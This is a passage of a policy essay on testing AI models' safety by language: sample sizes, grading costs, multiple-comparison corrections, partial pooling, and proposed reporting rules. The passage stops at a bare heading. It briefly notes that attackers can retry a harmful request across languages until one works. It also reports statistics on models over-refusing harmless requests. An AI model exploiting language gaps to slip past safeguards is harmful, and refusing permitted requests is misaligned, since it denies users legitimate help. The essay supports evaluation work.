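Comparing a model's unsafe response rates in English and Hindi involves only one difference, so this penalty doesn't apply and the figures of 745 and 520 need no further multiplying. The penalty does apply when the developer asks whether a change worked equally well in both languages. Suppose retraining cuts the unsafe response rate from 6% to 3% in English but only from 6% to 4.5% in Hindi. With separate prompts for each version and language, detecting that the improvement was smaller in Hindi would take about 6,400 prompts in each of the four sets.

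Matched prompts reduce that number, and they can also reduce the factor of four. The factor is smaller if the same prompts often improve in both English and Hindi, because those improvements partly cancel out when the developer subtracts one language's result from the other's. It remains four if the prompts that improve in English are unrelated to those that improve in Hindi.

The trial calculations also assume equal groups and similar variation within each. A tester can make the groups equal by running the same number of prompts in each language. The variation is less likely to be similar, because results vary more in a language where the model fails 30% of the time than in one where it fails 3%. There is also little reason to expect a typical gap between languages to be half of any particular figure. In tests of African languages, Claude Haiku 4.5's rate more than doubled while Grok 4.3's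 fell, so a developer should plan for the smallest gap it would want to know about.

### Who checks the prompts and the answers

The hardest part of running a larger test is finding people to check the translations and grade the answers. Human checks often cover only a small part of the test. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) tested 650 prompts in each language, but native speakers rated the translations of only 50. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, used 18 bilingual annotators to grade 3,000 answers, or 5% of the total.

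Published pay rates are modest. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which covers Southeast Asian languages, paid 50 university students $18 an hour to label and translate texts. The students included 15 Thai speakers but only three Filipino speakers. Zhao and colleagues paid $12 an hour and had ten people check each of 80 items in each of 13 language settings, a total of 10,400 judgements.

These rates give a rough cost for a test with 520 matched prompts. If checking each translation takes five minutes, and two people spend three minutes each grading the answer, each language takes about 95 hours of work. At $18 an hour, that is about $1,700 per language, or $69,000 for 40 languages. A test with 3,000 prompts would cost about $9,900 per language. The times are guesses, and the estimate leaves out recruitment, training and management. But even at ten times the price, the smaller test would cost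 less than $700,000 in 40 languages, which a leading AI company could easily afford.

Smaller organisations have much tighter limits. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (Küpers, 2026) describes a planned translation test for two dialects of Oshiwambo, which more than a million people speak in Namibia and Angola. The project has two paid translators and about 40 volunteers. The volunteers will rate translations of only 50 of the 600 items, and the budget did not cover a third person to check the reference translations by translating them back into English. Küpers acknowledges that the volunteers may not be neutral judges because they already support the project.

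Money helps less with tests of weapons risks, because a developer may struggle to find even two chemists who read Amharic well.

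## How to read results when many languages are tested at once

A developer who compares English with one other language usually accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, meaning a significant gap where there is none. If it makes 20 such comparisons and the model is equally safe in every language, the chance of at least one false alarm is much higher. For independent tests, it is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

On average, one of the 20 languages will look different from English by chance alone. If ten developers each publish a table like this, readers should expect about ten false alarms.

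The 20 comparisons are not independent, because they all use the same English result. If every language has the same number of prompts, this lowers the chance of at least one false alarm to about 42%. The average number of false alarms is still one, so they tend to come in clusters. If the model does unusually well on the English prompts by chance, several other languages will look unsafe at once. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) found a similar effect by simulating four equally good models that answered the same 400 questions. Comparing all six pairs of models produced at least one false difference 19% of the time, compared with 26% for independent tests.

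### Three corrections

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 languages, a gap counts as significant only if its P value is at most 0.05 ÷ 20, or 0.0025. The chance of any false alarm in the whole table is then at most 5%, even if the tests are correlated. Splitting the error allowance in this or a similar way is usual in drug trials, according to TGA's *Multiplicity issues in clinical trials* (2024), a paper on the website of Australia's drug regulator.

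The Holm correction gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and is slightly less strict. The tester sorts the P values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 20, the next with 0.05 ÷ 19, and so on, stopping at the first P value that exceeds its threshold. Holm never flags fewer languages than Bonferroni, so the main reason to use Bonferroni is that it's simpler.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows some false alarms but limits the false discovery rate, which is their expected share among the flagged languages. The tester sorts the P values from smallest to largest and multiplies each one's rank by 0.05 ÷ 20 to get its limit. The tester then finds the largest P value that is at or below its limit, and flags that language and every language with a smaller P value.

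The table applies all three to an invented test of 20 languages, in which the 15 languages not shown have P values above 0.05.

| Language | P value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 0.0004 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Hausa | 0.0026 | 0.0025 | 0.00263 | 0.0050 |
| Lao | 0.0060 | 0.0025 | 0.00278 | 0.0075 |
| Telugu | 0.0090 | 0.0025 | Already stopped | 0.0100 |
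| Thai | 0.0300 | 0.0025 | Already stopped | 0.0125 |

Without a correction, the tester would flag all five languages. Benjamini–Hochberg flags four, Holm two and Bonferroni one.

The result also depends on which comparisons the tester counts. Zhou and colleagues tested harmful requests written partly in Chinese or Spanish, using six comparisons chosen in advance. Three of the six showed differences of about five percentage points, with P values of 0.013, 0.013 and 0.021. A fourth had a smaller P value and was still significant after the Holm correction. The correction then multiplied the next smallest P value by five, giving 0.065, so none of the three was significant. When the researchers applied the correction to all 46 comparisons in the study, the adjusted P values were at least 0.41.

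Two of the three remained significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg method, applied to the same 46 comparisons. Many of the other comparisons had strong results, and under this method strong results make it easier for weaker ones to count as significant. A developer could therefore make a doubtful improvement look significant by adding comparisons that were bound to succeed.

Zhou and colleagues also had a second model judge grade the answers. Under this judge, two of the three differences were significant after a Holm correction for six comparisons, although no estimate moved by more than one point. The estimates and their margins of error show that the two judges mostly agreed, but a reader who saw only "significant" or "not significant" would think they disagreed.

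Correction also increases the number of prompts needed. Detecting a gap between unsafe response rates of 3% and 6% takes about 745 separate prompts per language without correction and about 1,420 with Bonferroni for 20 comparisons. For the matched prompts described earlier, the number rises from about 520 to 990. Beyond 20 comparisons the number grows slowly, and 100 comparisons would take about 1,780 separate prompts per language.

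### Whether to correct a search for hazards

In drug approval, a false positive usually means approving a drug that doesn't work. *Methods and Applications of Statistics in Clinical Trials, Volume 1* gives this as the reason regulators insist on strict control of false positives. Without that control, a company that tested a useless drug on 20 outcomes would have a good chance of finding one on which the drug seemed to help.

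In a search for unsafe languages, a false positive leads the developer to spend a few days checking a language that was fine, while a miss means the model goes on sale with a weakness nobody knows about. If the number of prompts stays the same, correcting for multiple comparisons makes false positives less likely but misses more likely. Suppose the unsafe response rate in one language is 6% instead of 3%. With 745 prompts per language, applying the Bonferroni correction raises the developer's chance of missing that language from 20% to 59%. With 300 prompts per language, the chance rises from 57% to 89%.

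Correction can also make a gap harder to detect when more languages are tested. A gap in Swahili with a P value of 0.01 would just pass Bonferroni in a test of five languages. If the developer added 15 more languages, the same gap would no longer be significant. A developer could therefore hide problems by testing more languages.

ICH E9, the international guideline on trial statistics, treats safety data differently from evidence that a drug works. The version published by the FDA says that testers who run many significance tests on side effects should allow for the number of tests, but that missing a real effect "is usually of more concern". It suggests using P values to flag differences that deserve more attention. For most trials, it recommends simply describing the side effects, with confidence intervals where they help, because a drug can have so many different side effects, many of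 them unforeseen, that a trial can rarely settle questions about them. It still warns readers to be careful with findings that haven't been corrected for the number of tests.

That approach works even better for language models than for drugs, because a tester can check a flagged language quickly. Applying Bonferroni while keeping the same power would take 675 extra prompts in each of 20 languages, or 13,500 in total. The developer could instead flag languages without a correction and run 1,000 new prompts in each flagged one. Even if it flagged five, it would need only 5,000 prompts, plus some in other languages for comparison. It would also get much better estimates for the languages that might have a problem.

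Correcting for multiple comparisons makes more sense when the developer benefits from the finding. If a company retrains its model, compares 20 languages before and after, and announces that Korean and Thai improved, those improvements should still be statistically significant after correction. The same goes for a company that advertises its model as safer than a rival's in certain languages. A regulator should probably also confirm that a gap is still significant after correction, or run a second test, before fining a developer for it.

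### Making the developer prove each language safe

So far, the tester has assumed that a language is as safe as English until the data show otherwise. Under that assumption, a developer benefits from a small test, because a small test rarely detects a difference. A regulator could reverse the burden of proof by setting a maximum unsafe response rate and requiring the developer to show that each language's rate is below it.

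For some risks, drug regulators already require companies to rule out harm above a set limit. *Use of Bayesian Hierarchical Models in the Presentation of Subgroup Analyses* (Rothmann 2021), a talk by an FDA statistician, describes the LEADER trial of the diabetes drug liraglutide. The company had to rule out a hazard ratio above 1.3, which would mean that the rate of heart attacks and similar events was more than 30% higher on the drug than on a placebo. The estimate was 0.87, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.78 to 0.97, well below 1.3, so the drug passed. If the trial had been too small, the interval would have been wide enough to include 1.3, and the company would have failed.

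A rule for language models might require the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate to be below 5% in every language. By the rule of three, a developer with no failures would need at least 60 prompts per language to pass. A developer with two failures in 100 prompts in any language would not pass, because the true failure rate in that language could still be about 6% or 7%.

This rule needs no correction for the number of languages. If the true rate in Lao is 5% or more, Lao passes by mistake at most 5% of the time. The model passes only if Lao and all the other languages pass, so the chance of wrongly approving it is also at most 5%, and adding languages cannot raise it. Regulators apply the same logic to new drugs for Alzheimer's disease, which have to improve both cognition and patients' overall condition.

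The exemption covers only the claim that the model is safe in every language. If the developer can test 20 languages and advertise the 14 that pass, any of those 14 claims could be wrong, and correction for multiple testing becomes relevant again.

The rule's weakness is that it fails many safe models. Suppose all 20 languages are truly below the ceiling and each has a 90% chance of passing. If the results are independent, the chance that all 20 pass is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Matched prompts would raise that chance somewhat, because an easy set of prompts is easy in every language. But a safe model would still fail most of the time unless its results were closely correlated across languages.

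A developer whose model must pass in all 20 languages can improve its chances by using more prompts or making the model safer. If the true rate is 3% in every language, about 830 prompts per language give each a 90% chance of passing under a 5% ceiling. For an 80% chance that all 20 pass, each needs a chance of about 98.9%, which takes about 1,400 prompts per language. If the developer instead lowers the true rate to 2%, all 20 will pass about 99% of the time with 830 prompts each. The rule therefore rewards developers for staying well below the ceiling, as a regulator would want. It also rewards them for testing fewer languages, since a model with a 3% rate and 830 prompts per language would pass 59% of the time if tested in only five.

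Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, had similar trouble proving that a system was reliable in each language. They studied classifiers that identify what a user wants from an assistant, such as setting an alarm. A company can let such a system act alone when its confidence is above a threshold and send the rest of the requests to a person. For each of 51 languages, the researchers looked for a threshold that would keep the error rate among automatic decisions to at most 5%, with 90% statistical confidence.

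With 150 labelled examples per language, about 30% of attempts succeeded on two of the systems and 2% on the third. With 500 examples, the success rates were 87%, 78% and 18%. Choosing the threshold that looked right on the examples, without requiring proof, led to error rates above 5% on new requests about half the time. A developer that merely aims for a 5% unsafe response rate in each language could easily have the same problem, although this was not a safety test.

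### Moving noisy results towards the average

If a language shows an unsafe response rate of 10% and the average is 4%, some of that difference is probably luck. Partial pooling, also called shrinkage, allows for this by moving each language's result towards the overall mean:

estimate = *w* × (the language's own rate) + (1 − *w*) × (the overall mean)

*w* = *b*² ÷ ( *b*² + *s*² )

Here *b* is the standard deviation of the true rates between languages, and *s* is the standard error of this language's result. If the true rates differ a lot between languages, *b* is large and each language's estimate stays close to its own result. If a language has few prompts, *s* is large and its estimate moves closer to the mean.

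Suppose the mean is 4% and the spread is 2 points. With 100 prompts, the standard error of a 10% rate is 3 points, so *w* is 2² ÷ (2² + 3²), or 31%, and the estimate is 5.8%. The table shows the results with more prompts.

| Prompts in the language | Weight on its own result | Estimate | Margin of error | Margin without pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31% | 5.8% | ± 3.3 | ± 5.9 |
| 300 | 57% | 7.4% | ± 2.6 | ± 3.4 |
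| 1,000 | 82% | 8.9% | ± 1.7 | ± 1.9 |

The FDA has used partial pooling to estimate how well drugs work in different groups of patients. Its draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), mentions some of the Drug Trials Snapshots and an analysis of the LEADER trial by region. The FDA's *Using Bayesian Statistical Approaches to Advance Our Ability to Evaluate Drug Products* says the resulting subgroup estimates are generally more accurate than those from analysing each subgroup in isolation.

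In the LEADER trial, partial pooling reduced the difference between liraglutide's estimated effects in Asia and North America. The hazard ratio moved from 0.62 to 0.80 in Asia and from 1.01 to 0.94 in North America. The original figures might have suggested that the drug protected Asian patients very well and did nothing for North American patients. The Asian estimate moved further because it was based on less data, and its interval became much narrower. Rothmann describes the method as a way to deal with "random highs and random lows".

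A second example from the same talk shows a drawback of reporting only the partially pooled estimate. In a trial of the arthritis drug upadacitinib, 5 of the 15 Black patients who took it responded, compared with 5 of the 11 who took the older drug methotrexate, so upadacitinib did worse by 12 percentage points. But it did better in the other groups, and partial pooling produced an estimate that it did 6 points better in Black patients. With only 26 Black patients, this may well be closer to the truth than the raw result, although the interval is wide, from 32 points worse to 43 points better. Still, someone who saw only the estimate would not know that the Black patients in the trial had done worse on the new drug. The FDA's table printed the raw counts beside the estimates, with a note explaining why they might not match.

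Partial pooling can seriously understate the danger in a language that is unlike the rest. Suppose the model gives unsafe answers to 20% of prompts in one language, and the mean and spread are still 4% and 2 points. With 100 prompts, partial pooling would lower the 20% to 7.2%. With 1,000, it would lower it to 15.4%. In practice, the tester must estimate the spread from the data, and such an extreme language would increase that estimate, so the understatement would be smaller. But partial pooling pulls results furthest towards the mean in the languages with the fewest prompts. These are likely to be low-resource languages, where researchers have found some of the largest gaps.

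Simple partial pooling assumes that, before seeing the data, the tester has no reason to expect one group to do worse than another. The FDA's draft guidance warns that this assumption is not always appropriate. For example, a cancer drug aimed at a certain molecule should work better in patients whose tumours have it. The guidance suggests putting such known differences into the model first and pooling only what remains.

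A developer could do that by pulling each language's result towards the average for similar languages. If low-resource languages had a mean of 8%, with the same spread of 2 points, the 10% result from 100 prompts would become 8.6% instead of 5.8%. This depends on grouping the languages sensibly, which is difficult because the amount of available text in a language often fails to predict how safe a model is in it. The guidance also describes methods that borrow less when a group's data conflict with the rest. These would keep an unusual language's result from being pulled too far towards the average, but the tester has to choose how quickly the borrowing declines, and should choose before seeing the results.

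Partial pooling also minimises the total squared error over all the groups, so overstating a rate by 3 points counts the same as understating it by 3 points. In a safety test, understating the rate is usually worse. A developer that publishes pooled estimates should therefore also publish the raw rates and the number of prompts, as the FDA did for upadacitinib.

### The worst language and the user's own

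Someone who uses a chatbot in Tamil needs to know how safe it is in Tamil, and they can't learn that from a good average or a bad result in Lao. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* therefore advises platforms to ask their suppliers for error rates per language and dialect, and recommends that regulators require results by language for the populations a service actually serves.

For deliberate misuse, the risk depends on the weakest language the model understands, whether or not customers use it. That language may not be a low-resource one, so testing only languages with little training data can miss it. Zhang and colleagues found Grok least safe in English. The gap was widest in the eight configurations without extended reasoning, which gave unsafe answers 35.4% of the time in English and 18.8% in Bengali. With reasoning, the rates were 10.0% and 6.8%.

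The highest unsafe response rate in a table usually overstates the true rate for that language, because a language often ranks worst partly through bad luck. Suppose a model has a true unsafe response rate of 5% in all 20 languages. With 100 prompts per language, the worst language will show a rate of about 9.4% on average. With 300 prompts it will show about 7.5%, and with 1,000 about 6.3%. A developer that publishes only its worst result would therefore look better if it ran more prompts per language and worse if it tested more languages, even if the model stayed the same.

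Partial pooling corrects much of this exaggeration. In the example, the results would vary about as much as chance predicts, so the estimated spread between languages would be close to zero and all 20 estimates would move to about 5%. Using new prompts to retest the three or four languages that look worst is more reliable, because chance in the first set of prompts no longer affects the result.

The worst result among 20 tested languages can also understate the risk, because the model may be less safe in one of the hundreds of other languages it can partly understand. Testing more prompts in the same 20 languages would not reveal this.

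Even a perfectly accurate unsafe response rate for the worst language would understate what a patient attacker can do, because the attacker can try the same request in every language until one works. If each of 20 languages has a 5% unsafe response rate and the failures are unrelated, a given request will work in at least one of them 64% of the time. The failures probably overlap, which would lower that figure. A developer who uses matched prompts can measure the actual rate by counting the prompts that fail in at least one language.

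However, this count is sensitive to grading errors. If the model judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers in each language, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on about 18% of prompts in at least one of 20 languages. People would need to check the flagged answers before the developer published the result.

### Separating planned tests from exploration

A tester can avoid much of the trouble with multiple comparisons by choosing one main question beforehand. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* tested Llama 3.1 8B, which gave no unsafe answers to 75 prompts in English and five to eight in each of five other languages. These counts are too small to rank the five languages, so the paper relies on a single test comparing all five together with English, which gave P = 0.0013.

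That is fairly good evidence that the model was less safe outside English, but it doesn't show whether Swahili (eight unsafe answers) was worse than Tagalog (five). The P value is also probably too small, because the test treats 375 answers to translations of the same 75 prompts as if they came from unrelated prompts.

Yao and colleagues used a more careful version of this approach. They first explored the subject with 150 requests in each of 51 languages, then wrote a plan that fixed a new sample of 1,000 requests, the three systems to test, a confidence threshold of 0.9 and one main measure. The measure was how much more often a system acted alone on the English version of a request than on another version, counting only requests it had understood correctly in both. They averaged this gap over the 50 other languages, which left only three tests, one per system, and applied the Holm correction.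 The gap was between 8.6 and 11.7 percentage points, and all three results were statistically significant after correction (P < 0.001).

For individual languages, the researchers used a simultaneous confidence band, which widens the 50 intervals just enough that all of them are correct together 95% of the time. The band also accounts for the same requests being used in every language. All three systems handled a smaller share of requests automatically in every other language than in English, and the difference was distinguishable from chance in 44 to 47 of the 50 languages, depending on the system. In the earlier exploration of one of these systems, which used 150 requests, the difference was distinguishable in only 23. A developer could publish a similar band beside its unsafe response rates so that readers could compare any language with English without having to correct for multiple comparisons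 themselves.

Yao and colleagues labelled everything outside the plan as exploratory, including their most practical finding, that translating requests into English before the system classified them reduced the average gap to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. A company should repeat the test before relying on this finding, though the label doesn't mean the finding is wrong.

A plan is more convincing if outsiders can see it before the results exist, because they can then check whether the researchers changed the question after a disappointing result. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models*, published the full design of a study in eight languages before reporting any outcomes, though the study is about computing efficiency rather than safety. They listed five hypotheses, put them under one Holm correction, and will use simulations to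 choose the final sample size before they freeze the design. They note that small studies tend to exaggerate the effects they find, since only an unusually large estimate reaches significance in a small sample.

Zhou and colleagues also chose their six main comparisons in advance, but recorded them only in their own experiment files, so readers can't verify this independently. The 13.7-point difference they found for Mistral Small 4 in Spanish was exploratory, but it remained significant after a Holm correction for all 12 comparisons across the four models, with an adjusted P value of about 0.00001. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference on those 190 requests, but the correction can't show whether it would appear with other requests or a different translation system.

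## Arguments over a requirement and the forms it could take

Testers know how to plan and interpret safety tests by language, but few developers publish the results. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found that only four, two of them Claude models, reported any multilingual safety evaluation. An earlier survey found five of 24. The surveys covered different models, but neither suggests that developers are adopting the practice on their own.

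### What each side wants

In *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024), Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange proposed that the European Union make reporting by language compulsory. To support this, they gave five leading models 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in each of the EU's 24 official languages. The sample was too small to rank the languages, so they looked for an overall trend. GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 complied with harmful requests more often in languages with less text on the web. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 405B showed no clear trend.

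The researchers tested how often models refuse harmless requests that look harmful. No model refused these significantly more often in low-resource languages, but some refused most of them in every language. In a language with a moderate amount of text online, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with about 1% of harmful requests and refused about 71% of the harmless ones, while GPT-4o complied with about 6% and refused about 37%.

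Under the proposal, developers of models with systemic risk would report how capable the models are in the EU's 24 official languages and how vulnerable they are to jailbreaks in all languages. The law would set no pass mark at first, because researchers have not agreed on a standard test. Kanepajs and colleagues expect standards to follow, just as EU limits on emissions tightened after companies had to disclose their emissions. They also argue that a model that is safe in only some languages could breach the ban on language discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. No developer could test every language, so a regulator would still have to choose which ones to require.

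The Frontier Model Forum takes no position on a legal requirement. In its July 2026 brief, it recommends that results be broken down by language "rather than collapsed into a single aggregate score", but doesn't specify who should see them. It also calls for disclosure norms under which companies are open about methods and "aggregate results" but keep sensitive test items private. "Aggregate results" probably means rates rather than individual prompts, but a company could read it as permission to publish one pooled rate. Still, because the recommendation comes from the industry itself, it is hard for developers to argue that reporting by language is unreasonable in principle.

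In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other groups asked the US Senate for mandatory, independent evaluations. They argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They didn't mention languages, but Anthropic's tables of results by language are a good example of this limit, since the company published them voluntarily and later stopped.

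Some developers have asked for less disclosure. In the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, filed in the German parliament's lobby register, a group of model providers asked that the EU's Code of Practice let them provide "a general statement explaining any testing carried out on the model" instead of describing every test and result. A company could satisfy that with one sentence saying it had tested in several languages.

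Trade groups and think tanks made a broader case against New York's RAISE Act while it was still a bill. R Street's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* called mandatory testing before release a barrier to entry for small companies. The groups also warned that consumers might be less protected if developers spent their time on compliance checklists. Neither they nor the model providers were writing about languages, so their objections apply here only by extension.

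### Cost and scarce experts

Running the prompts is cheap. Kanepajs and colleagues paid about $135 in model fees for 24,000 answers, but they relied on machine translation and a model judge. A native speaker checked 19 Latvian translations of harmful prompts that GPT-4o had answered and found that two had become harmless in translation. One request about exploiting people had become a request about benefiting from their strengths. Removing those two lowers GPT-4o's unsafe response rate in Latvian from 7.4% (19 of 256) to 6.7% (17 of 254).

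Most of the cost of a reliable test therefore goes to paying people, and a leading developer can easily afford it. The demand on staff time is a stronger objection. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, another paper in the German register, warns that some EU provisions would "draw upon finite risk management resources" without clear added value. A safety team with a month left before release might do more good by fixing a known weakness than by commissioning tests in Lao.

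That argument is weak when the developer has already run the tests, because publishing the results takes almost no extra work. It is stronger for languages the developer hasn't tested, which a rule could phase in. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, objects to calling transparency an "additional burden". Her point is fair as a statement of priorities, but the work would still take time.

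A rule covering only the largest developers would address most of the concern about small companies. Kanepajs and colleagues recommend starting this way, and California and New York already reserve their heavier duties for large developers.

Tests of weapons and hacking risks are harder to extend to more languages. Experts who speak each language are scarce. The Forum also points out that sensitive prompts can leak through translators, translation services and grading platforms, and that export controls may limit who can read them. It suggests that government AI safety institutes bring the experts together and provide secure facilities. Until they do, a rule could reasonably require these tests in only a few languages.

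### Whether a public table helps attackers

Reporting that a model helps with 20% of harmful requests in one language would show attackers where to start, but they can find this out for themselves. *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) has already compared ten widely used models in 79 languages, and Kanepajs and colleagues spent less than $200 on their entire study. Ordinary users and business customers are much less likely to run such tests, so secrecy mostly keeps the results from them.

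The objection is stronger for weapons and hacking, where a single success could do enormous damage. A rule could send those results only to the regulator and make the rest public. It could also allow a delay, since security researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a software flaw before they publish it. A developer that found a weakness in one language just before release could tell the regulator at once and the public 90 days later, although people would use the model in the meantime without knowing about the weakness.

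In either case, developers should publish rates and keep the prompts private. Kanepajs and colleagues withheld their translated prompts so that other developers' models would not learn from harmful material. Privacy also helps keep test questions out of training data. Uppadhyay and colleagues checked seven recent models for signs that they had seen questions from public multilingual benchmarks during training. They found such signs for 68% of model-language combinations on one older benchmark and less than 2% on several newer ones. A regulator or auditor could hold a copy of the prompts so that someone outside the company could check them.

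### Noise that readers take for fact

Readers will rank the languages in any table, even when the ranking is mostly due to chance. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* gives the example of a system with a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages. With 100 cases per language, the gap between the highest and lowest measured rates will still average 9.2 percentage points.

A developer can address this by publishing the gap it found beside the gap that chance alone would produce. To estimate the chance gap, the tester shuffles the results among the languages thousands of times and measures the gap each time. The same paper did this for moderation models in 11 languages. Excluding Hindi, one small model flagged harmless messages at rates that differed by up to 9.9 percentage points between languages. Chance would have produced a gap of about 11.6 points, so there was no sign of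 a real difference. A larger model missed veiled hate speech at rates that differed by up to 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 expected by chance.

The scoring method can also change a ranking. Migone applied three scoring schemes to the same answers, and nine of the ten models changed rank. A rule should therefore fix the scoring method in advance. These problems don't justify publishing only a pooled figure, because a reader who assumes that a pooled rate of 5% applies in every language is also making a mistake and has no way of noticing it.

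### Developers that avoid bad results

If the law requires a result for every language tested, a developer can avoid reporting a bad result by testing fewer languages. Requiring results for every supported language doesn't solve this, because developers also decide which languages they support. Kanepajs and colleagues found in 2024 that OpenAI and Google listed 22 of the 24 official EU languages for their chatbots, while Mistral listed seven for its model, Meta six and Anthropic three. The lists had little to do with safety, since Anthropic's model had the shortest list and one of the lowest unsafe response rates. A rule based on these lists would have required about seven times as many results from OpenAI as from Anthropic.

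A rule based on actual use could instead cover any language with more than, say, 100,000 weekly users. A company could still block a language, but it would lose those customers.

A company could also respond to a requirement by staying out of the country. In December 2026, Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he warned that if Britain acted alone, it could lose access to technology developed overseas. That risk depends on how large the market is and how much the law demands. Leading developers still sell their models in California and the EU, which both impose reporting duties, and publishing existing results demands much less than submitting to an outside test. Latvia could hardly insist on results for Latvian by itself, since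 the language has about 1.3 million native speakers in the EU, but the EU can insist on results for all 24 of its official languages.

A rule about how to present results would also not affect developers that publish none. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports on a study of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. The companies published a safety result for 31 of the models, and had done so by launch day for only nine. They may have tested the others privately. A law would have to require such companies to test and publish, and it would be difficult to enforce for models that anyone can download.

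### When a pooled score is enough

Some pooled rates, such as Claude Fable 5.1's on child safety requests, are so low that a table of results by language would add almost nothing. A rule could excuse a developer from publishing the table when the pooled rate is low enough that no language could exceed some limit, such as 1%.

The exemption would be harder to earn with more languages. If each language had an equal share of the prompts, the pooled failure rate would have to be at most 0.14% across seven languages, or 0.025% across 40, to guarantee a rate of at most 1% in every language. To show a rate of 0.025% or less with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 12,000 prompts without a failure.

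An exempt developer should still publish its model's over-refusal rate and the model judge's accuracy for each language, because frequent over-refusal or an inaccurate judge could explain a very low rate of harmful responses. If it publishes those figures, it might as well publish the full results by language.

### What a language label leaves out

A result labelled "Hindi" may not hold for people who write Hindi in Latin letters, as many do online. The hate speech tests in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* used Hindi in Latin script. The three guard models tested, which screen messages for harm, missed between 40% and 77% of veiled hate in Hindi, more than in any other language. They also flagged the fewest harmless messages in Hindi, so false alarm rates alone would have made Hindi speakers appear the best served.

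The test included no Hindi in its usual script, so it can't show how much the script mattered. The researchers also have a commercial interest in the subject, since all three work for or advise a company that builds systems to detect harmful behaviour online. But they used public test data and released the results for every case.

The Forum treats culture as a separate problem from language. An answer about biological materials, for instance, may be more dangerous in a country that does little to control access to them. The Forum also cites an exercise in Singapore in which more than 350 people from nine Asian countries got models to produce over 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages. A report with a single row for Spanish would not show any such differences among some 20 Spanish-speaking countries.

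Adding more languages can make this problem worse. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that 56% of the multilingual test data they examined had been translated from English, and that the data sets with the most languages tended to reflect local culture least. They worry that multilingual evaluation could become "performative", appearing inclusive while support for many languages remains shallow. A law requiring results in 100 languages would probably lead to a lot of machine translation. This is a serious objection to requiring a very long list of languages, but it doesn't justify a pooled figure, which hides differences between languages, dialects and regions.

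### Five forms of rule

A legislature that wants reporting by language still has to decide what to demand. The table compares five options.

| Form of rule | What the public learns | Main cost | How a developer could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public table for every language tested | Rates in the languages the developer chose | Very little beyond existing tests | Test fewer languages |
| Required tiers of languages | Rates in every listed language, more precise for some | Translators and graders for new languages | Do careless work in the lower tiers |
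| Full report to the regulator, with a public summary | Whatever the summary includes | Regulators who can read and check the reports | Write a vague summary |
| Plan with reasons and waivers | Which languages the developer meant to test, and why | Writing and reviewing plans | Set easy goals or ask for waivers |
| Follow-up testing after release | Weaknesses that appear later, and whether fixes worked | Repeated tests | Promise tests and delay them |

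The public table would probably be the easiest to pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI legislation up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that modest state measures modelled on industry practice had become law while the most ambitious ones had failed. Anthropic has already published such tables.

Congress could add a table of results by language to a wider bill. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) describes a draft, the Great American AI Act, that would require developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety reports before releasing new frontier models and to submit to outside audits. NetChoice, a trade group, objected that the audits and data-sharing could expose trade secrets. That objection hardly applies to the table, because an unsafe response rate in Korean reveals little about how a company built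 its model. The draft would also bar states for three years from regulating how AI models are developed, which might block a state rule on languages.

Required tiers of testing prevent developers from choosing only their best languages. A regulator could ask for 3,000 prompts in each of ten languages, 520 in each of another 20, and 100 in each of another 50. At the rates used earlier ($18 an hour and 11 minutes per prompt), checking and grading would cost about $150,000 per model, plus recruitment and management. The 100-prompt tests would be crude, but they would reveal a language in which the model helps with 20% of harmful requests.

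A confidential report, like the one that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice send to the AI Office, suits results that nobody should publish, such as those on weapons. It depends on officials having the time and skill to act on it. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, said of the Great American AI Act that without federal workers to enforce it, "it's just words on paper".

A plan records the developer's reasons before there are any results, so outsiders can see whether the developer later dropped a language. But a plan doesn't produce results, and the FDA's diversity action plans are still not compulsory almost four years after Congress required them. A plan would work better alongside a table of results than in place of one.

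Follow-up testing can catch problems that nobody foresaw before release. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight* (2026) quotes CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, as calling monitoring after release "a crucial practice". Developers disagree with regulators about how often to repeat evaluations. In the position paper on the EU Code, providers called a duty to do so every six months "overly burdensome" and wanted to repeat them only after material changes. For languages, the providers' alternative may be stricter. Anthropic published system cards for new Claude models in February, April, May and September 2026, so testing every new model would mean testing more than twice a year. The six-month rule would matter mainly for older models still on sale.

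### Who picks the languages

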